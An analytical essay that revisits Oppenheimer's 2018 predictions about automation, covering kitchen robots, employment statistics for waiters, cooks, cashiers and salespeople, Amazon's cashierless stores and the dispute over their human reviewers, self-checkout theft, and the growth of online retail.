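The machines that work all do jobs that engineers arranged so that the robot doesn't have to deal with variety. Someone has already washed and cut the salad, the chips come in a basket and the rice comes out of a hopper. Bishel explains in *Robots Invade Restaurants* that cooking from scratch involves thousands of small movements, such as opening a refrigerator and grabbing a jar. Tomatoes differ in size and ripeness, wet lettuce sticks together, and a grip firm enough for a jar will crush a strawberry. A kitchen is full of the clutter and irregular objects that Frey and Osborne named as obstacles in 2013.

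Bishel quotes Blaine Hurst, then Panera's chief executive, as saying that the craft of making food is "hard to replicate with robotics". So the chain that introduced Oppenheimer to ordering screens had no plans to automate its kitchens in the same way. Ha, a restaurant owner who also runs a robotics company, similarly argued in The Spoon that a restaurant changes too much from moment to moment for a robot to do everything yet.

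General-purpose robots could change this, because one machine can learn many tasks. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That same autumn the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested ordinary language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, even though it wasn't built specifically to control a body.

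Neither result is about food, and car parts are rigid and identical. The reliability is also too low for a kitchen. If a dish took 20 steps and the robot had an independent 96% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the dish without a mistake only 0.96^20 ≈ 44% of the time. A robot that notices its errors and tries again would do better, and these systems are improving quickly, so we can't infer much about 2030 from this calculation. But it may help explain why the humanoid at the Tesla Diner, which opened in Hollywood in 2025, was posing for selfies and serving popcorn, according to Illumin, a University of Southern California magazine.

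### Employment since 2018

The figures below use 2018, the year the book came out, as a baseline. The 2018 figures are from the Economic Policy Institute's *The 10 occupations with the largest projected job growth*, which uses official data. The later ones are from three Bureau of Labor Statistics profiles: *Cooks*, *Food and Beverage Serving and Related Workers*, and the one on waiters.

| US occupation | 2018 | Latest figure | Official projection |
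| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,635,000 | 2,284,400 (2025) | +2% by 2035 |
| Restaurant cooks | 1,362,000 | 1,417,500 (2025) | +12% by 2035 |
| Fast-food workers | 3,704,000 | 3,796,000 (2024) | +6% by 2034 |

The number of waiters fell by 13%, while restaurant cooks increased by 4%. The fast-food figures aren't comparable, because the newer category also includes counter attendants in places such as cafeterias and coffee shops. The number of fast-food workers could easily have fallen despite the apparent gain of 92,000.

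The pandemic closed restaurants in the middle of the period, so the figures support Oppenheimer's expectation about waiters less than they first appear to. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics survey counted only 1.8 million waiters in May 2021. The surveys differ in method, but the gap between the counts is large enough to show that restaurants hired a great many waiters again after reopening, even though kiosks and serving robots were by then easy to buy.

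The Bureau also estimated the lasting damage the pandemic alone might do. It expected 2,711,400 waiters in 2029 without the pandemic and 2,276,900 if the pandemic had a strong lasting impact, according to *Waiters and waitresses, projected employment levels in target year*. The actual figure for 2025 is within 8,000 of the lower projection. So the pandemic could account for the whole decline without robots, though a match with one scenario doesn't prove that it did. The two causes are also hard to separate, because restaurants adopted some ordering technology in response to the pandemic.

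Cooks also lost work in the pandemic, but by 2025 there were more of them than in 2018. Takeaway meals probably explain much of the difference between cooks and waiters, because they need a cook but no waiter. Ordering screens may explain some of it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics cites both takeaway meals and ordering kiosks when it explains why it expects so little growth for waiters.

Even employment of restaurant cooks has fallen short of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections. The Bureau projected that from 2018 to 2028 the number of restaurant cooks would grow by 21.9% and the number of waiters by 6.5%. If that growth had been linear, there would have been about 1.57 million cooks and 2.75 million waiters by 2025, roughly 150,000 and 470,000 more than there were. Official projections, including the current ones, therefore deserve some caution. The outlook for fast-food cooks has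 already changed from decline in the 2023–33 edition of O\*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* to slow growth in the 2025–35 edition.

Short-order cooks are the only type of cook whose numbers the Bureau now expects to fall, by 5% between 2025 and 2035. *Cooks* attributes the decline to restaurants replacing them with restaurant cooks, who can make more kinds of dishes, and not to robots.

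## Self-checkout and cashierless stores

In the prologue, Oppenheimer listed car-park cashier among the jobs that were disappearing in the United States. In the first chapter, he wrote that machines that read prices were already replacing cashiers in many shops and supermarkets. He meant self-checkout tills, where shoppers scan and pay for their own goods. He saw online shopping and robots that could answer customers' questions as threats to salespeople.

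Oppenheimer had met a few of these robots. One outside a menswear shop at Akihabara station in Tokyo sang, danced and waved passers-by in. Another was in a Silicon Valley branch of Lowe's, a home-improvement chain. It was a white tower on wheels, about 1.70 metres tall, with a tablet on its chest and advertisements on its back. Its maker, Fellow Robots, gave it no arms or legs for fear of frightening people who met it coming round a corner. Oppenheimer asked for a light bulb, chose one from a dozen pictures and followed the robot to aisle 12, though it kept stopping when people crossed its path.

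Marco Mascorro, the head of Fellow Robots, told Oppenheimer that the robot hadn't eliminated any jobs. It also counted the stock in a shop with more than 50,000 items, which left the staff free to advise customers on tasks such as mending a tap. Oppenheimer half nodded, but on his way out he wondered whether the robot would soon give that advice too. Software now can, but customers can use it on their phones without a robot in the aisle. Stock-counting robots haven't always succeeded either. Walmart stopped using another company's shelf-scanning robots in 2020, when it had them in about 500 stores.

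Oppenheimer also wrote about Amazon Go, which opened to the public in Seattle on 22 January 2018. Its main attraction was that customers did not have to queue to pay, though a long queue formed outside when it opened. He called it a fully automated supermarket, but it was a small convenience store, and people still stocked the shelves and made the sandwiches. He repeated press reports that Amazon planned 20 such stores within two years and 2,000 within ten. Amazon had denied the larger figure when it first appeared in 2016, though Bloomberg reported later in 2018 that the company was considering up to 3,000 by 2021.

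### How a cashierless store works

A cashierless store has no till. Sensors record what each shopper takes, and the store charges them for it. Amazon calls its system Just Walk Out.

Shoppers entering a cashierless store identify themselves with an app or a bank card, or in some places with their palm or a staff badge. The system links each shopper to a payment method and assigns them a numeric code that lasts until they leave (Amazon, 2024). They get a new code on each visit.

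Cameras follow a shopper round the shop and detect when her hand touches a product, while shelf sensors measure the change in weight. Software combines this data to identify what has left the shelf and who has it, then adds the item to her virtual basket. If she puts an item back, the software removes it from the basket. When she walks out, the system charges her and sends a receipt.

The system can have trouble when two people reach for the same shelf at once, or when someone leaves a yoghurt among the cheeses. The shelf can detect that something has gone, but not who took it. The software therefore estimates its confidence in each decision. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, told Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*, that a person may check the video if confidence falls below a threshold. People also review some decisions that came close to the threshold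 and label recordings to train the software.

Automated checkout works much better for a snack than for a weekly shop. If the software flags one item in a hundred as uncertain, a shopper with three items has about a 3% chance of needing a human check, while a shopper with 50 items has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99^50).

Kumar himself gave other reasons why the system didn't suit supermarkets. People buying a lot of groceries want to know how much they have spent and whether their coupons have worked, but with Just Walk Out they can't find out until the receipt comes. Amazon was also rearranging its supermarkets, and it had to retrain the system for each new layout or range of products.

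Cashierless stores also cost more to equip than self-checkout. The number of cameras and sensors depends on the floor area, so a big shop is expensive to equip even when it is half empty. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that the hardware for the first Amazon Go, in Seattle, had cost more than $1 million. A set of four self-checkout machines cost about $125,000 in the same decade. The Seattle shop was a prototype and the equipment has probably become cheaper since, but a retailer with a large shop and a tight budget would still choose self-checkout.

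### The dispute over human reviewers

In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing Just Walk Out from the 28 Amazon Fresh supermarkets and two Whole Foods stores in the US that used it. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that more than 1,000 people worked remotely on the system. According to a summary in *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, these workers had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in mid-2022, when Amazon's target was 20 to 50 per 1,000. Many news outlets concluded that the artificial intelligence was really people in India watching shoppers on video.

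Amazon called this untrue. It wrote that its staff labelled data to improve the software but "don't watch live video of shoppers to generate receipts". Kumar told Del Rey that the figure of 700 "sounds high". He agreed that people had labelled a large share of the early transactions in the big stores, but said they had done so afterwards, for training. He also said that people checked a small share of receipts before customers got them, but wouldn't say how small.

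The two accounts are closer than they look. Amazon denied that anyone watched *live* video, but people could still have checked recordings a few minutes later, and Kumar more or less confirmed that they did. Nobody outside the company knows how many receipts they checked. The number matters for Oppenheimer's argument because a person who decides from a video whether a shopper took one yoghurt or two is doing part of a cashier's job remotely, and probably for less money. Amazon really had automated the cashier's work if people checked only 2% of sales, but had just moved it elsewhere if they checked most of them.

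Touch To Go, a shop that opened at Tokyo's Takanawa Gateway station in March 2020, has a simpler way of handling doubtful cases. It also tracks shoppers with ceiling cameras and shelf sensors, but at the exit customers stop at a screen that lists the items the system has registered, confirm the list and pay. They can correct mistakes on the spot, so the shop has less need of remote reviewers. Customers therefore still have to go through a checkout, though their items are usually already listed when they reach it.

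Amazon made a similar compromise in its supermarkets, replacing Just Walk Out with the Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner, scales and a screen. Shoppers sign in, scan and weigh their goods as they go, see a running total and leave through a special lane. Kumar said the carts would always be cheaper, because their number depends on how many people are shopping rather than on the size of the shop. But unlike Just Walk Out, the Dash Cart requires customers to do some of the scanning, so it is essentially a mobile self-checkout.

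### The end of Amazon Go

Amazon never came near 2,000 stores. In January 2026 it announced that it would close all its remaining Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops, 15 and 57 respectively, according to Fortune (2026). VendingMarketWatch's *What Amazon’s store closures may signal for unattended retail* reported that most would close by 1 February, and those in California somewhat later because of state rules. In September 2025 Amazon had announced that it would close its 19 Fresh convenience stores in Britain and turn five of them into Whole Foods shops, according to Asian Trader.

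Amazon said it hadn't found "the right economic model needed for large-scale expansion". Zak Stambor, an analyst at eMarketer, similarly told Asian Trader that the stores had shown what was technically possible but not what was economically viable.

Not all the US closures are evidence against the technology. The American Fresh supermarkets had given up Just Walk Out almost two years before they closed, and were using ordinary tills and smart trolleys by then. The closures of the Go stores and the British Fresh shops are better evidence, because those shops were small and the system is supposed to work best in small shops. But a shop can also fail because of its rent, prices or food, and many Go stores depended on office workers, who came in less often after the pandemic.

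Other companies have kept buying the system. It was in about 140 of their shops in April 2024 and in more than 360, across five countries, by 2026. Most are in stadiums, airports, hospitals and universities. Amazon also uses it in the break rooms of more than 40 of its North American warehouses.

In these places, shorter queues are often a bigger attraction than savings on wages. At a stadium, thousands of people want a drink during the same short break, and many give up when they see the queue. Lumen Field in Seattle reported 85% more transactions and 112% more sales per game after it opened its first Just Walk Out shop, and it now has nine. A hospital cafeteria cut waiting times from 25 minutes to 3. These figures come from Amazon's advertising, which leaves out unhappy customers, but Lumen Field's decision to keep adding shops is stronger evidence. An ordinary supermarket has less to gain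 on a Tuesday morning, when it has no such queue.

Cashierless stores do eliminate some jobs. Amazon advertises that they let shops stay open all night without staff, which suits hospitals with a night shift. But if a hospital had no shop open at 3 a.m. before, opening one without staff at that hour doesn't replace a cashier.

### Self-checkout and theft

Self-checkout is less spectacular than cashierless stores but has spread much further. The shopper scans each item and puts it in a bagging area, where many machines compare its weight with the expected one, and then pays. One employee typically watches several machines, checks the ages of customers buying alcohol and sorts out errors. The machine does rather little of the cashier's work, most of which passes to the customer, as with self-order kiosks in restaurants.

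Most large American supermarket chains already had self-checkout machines before Oppenheimer's book came out. The machines handled 29% of transactions at US food retailers in 2020, up from 23% a year earlier, according to FMI, the food industry's trade association. The pandemic contributed to the increase because shoppers wanted to keep their distance and shops were short of staff.

The main drawback of self-checkout is theft, along with honest mistakes that are hard to distinguish from it. A shopper may pay for onions and take avocados, or fail to notice that an item didn't scan. Adrian Beck, a criminologist at the University of Leicester, estimated in *Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018) that a shop with 55% to 60% of its transactions going through self-checkout could expect stock losses about 31% higher than average.

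A supermarket with $20 million in annual sales that loses 1.5% of its stock by value would lose $300,000 a year. Losses 31% higher would cost it another $93,000, about the annual pay of three full-time American cashiers. Leaving aside the cost of buying and maintaining them, the machines are worth having if they replace more than three full-time cashiers. They may well not be worth having in a small shop that rarely has more than one cashier on duty.

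The retailers that have cut back on self-checkout fit this pattern fairly well. Dollar General, a discount chain with small, thinly staffed shops, removed it from about 12,000 of them in 2024 and gave theft as a reason. Target, whose stores are much larger, kept the machines but limited them to ten items in most stores. Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England, removed self-checkout from all but two of its 28 shops, mainly because it wanted its staff to talk to customers. Oppenheimer expected human service to survive as a luxury in restaurants, and Booths, known as an upmarket grocer, treats staffed tills in much the same way.

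Laws may also limit the savings. In 2025 the city of Long Beach, California, began requiring large food and drug stores to have at least one employee to watch every three self-checkout machines.

### Online shopping

Oppenheimer thought online shopping was the most immediate danger to physical shops. He cited the department store Macy's, which announced 10,100 job cuts and 68 closures in 2017, and a Credit Suisse forecast that 8,600 American shops would close that year, compared with 6,163 in the recession year of 2008. Physical shops still made more than 80% of retail sales, but Oppenheimer quoted the business press on a "retail apocalypse" with no end in sight.

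Oppenheimer relied mainly on Rex Nutting, a columnist at MarketWatch. Nutting calculated that Amazon needed about half as many workers as Macy's to sell $100 worth of goods, and that each job it created destroyed two or three others. If Amazon kept growing at the same rate, its annual revenue (which Oppenheimer mistakenly calls profits) would reach $500 billion within five years, and most physical shops would disappear. The revenue forecast was very accurate, since Amazon took in $514 billion in 2022, but the prediction about shops was wrong. Online sales rose from about 10% of US retail sales in 2018 to about 16% in 2024, which left shops with about 84%. Much of Amazon's revenue comes from other businesses, such as cloud computing, and much of its retail growth probably came at the expense of other websites.

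Oppenheimer also cited an optimistic study that Michael Mandel and Bret Swanson wrote for a group of technology executives. They calculated that online retail had created 355,000 American jobs between 2007 and 2017, while physical shops had lost 51,000, and that the online jobs paid better, at $17.40 an hour against $13.80. Oppenheimer noted that sceptics distrusted the study because technology companies had paid for it. The comparison also begins just before a deep recession, so it mixes the recession's effects with those of the internet. Even if the totals are right, a sales assistant in a small town can't necessarily take a job in a warehouse 100 miles away.

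Oppenheimer expected salespeople who kept their jobs to become advisers, like the "geniuses" in Apple's shops. Best Buy, an electronics chain, already had 300 former shop staff visiting customers at home. But he thought it would be very hard to find other work for the millions of salespeople, receptionists and waiters who would lose their jobs.

### Cashiers and salespeople since 2018

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts both occupations in its annual survey of employers. These are rounded figures.

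| US occupation | May 2018 | May 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cashiers | 3.64 million | 3.15 million | −13% |
| Retail salespersons | 4.45 million | 3.80 million | −15% |

These are large declines for six years in which the economy grew, and they support Oppenheimer more clearly than the figures for waiters and cooks do. They are weaker evidence for his claims about machines. Self-checkout replaces cashiers, but hardly any machine in a shop does a salesperson's job, and sales jobs declined at least as much. Something that affects both groups, probably online shopping, must have mattered a great deal.

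A rough calculation suggests that shops' shrinking share of retail sales accounts for a little under half of the decline in both cashiers and salespeople. If shops had kept their 90% share, they would have sold about 7% more in 2024. If they had also hired 7% more staff, there would have been about 220,000 more cashiers and 270,000 more salespeople. The true fraction could easily be higher or lower, because staffing doesn't rise in step with sales, and many cashiers work in petrol stations and restaurants. The rest of the decline has several possible causes besides self-checkout, including the pandemic and shops making do with fewer staff.

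The two occupations differ more in the official projections. The Bureau expected the number of cashiers to fall by about 10%, or more than 300,000 jobs, from 2024 to 2034, and the number of retail salespeople to change little. Since online shopping threatens both occupations, most of that difference probably reflects self-checkout and other ways of paying without a cashier. About 2.8 million Americans would still be working as cashiers in 2034.
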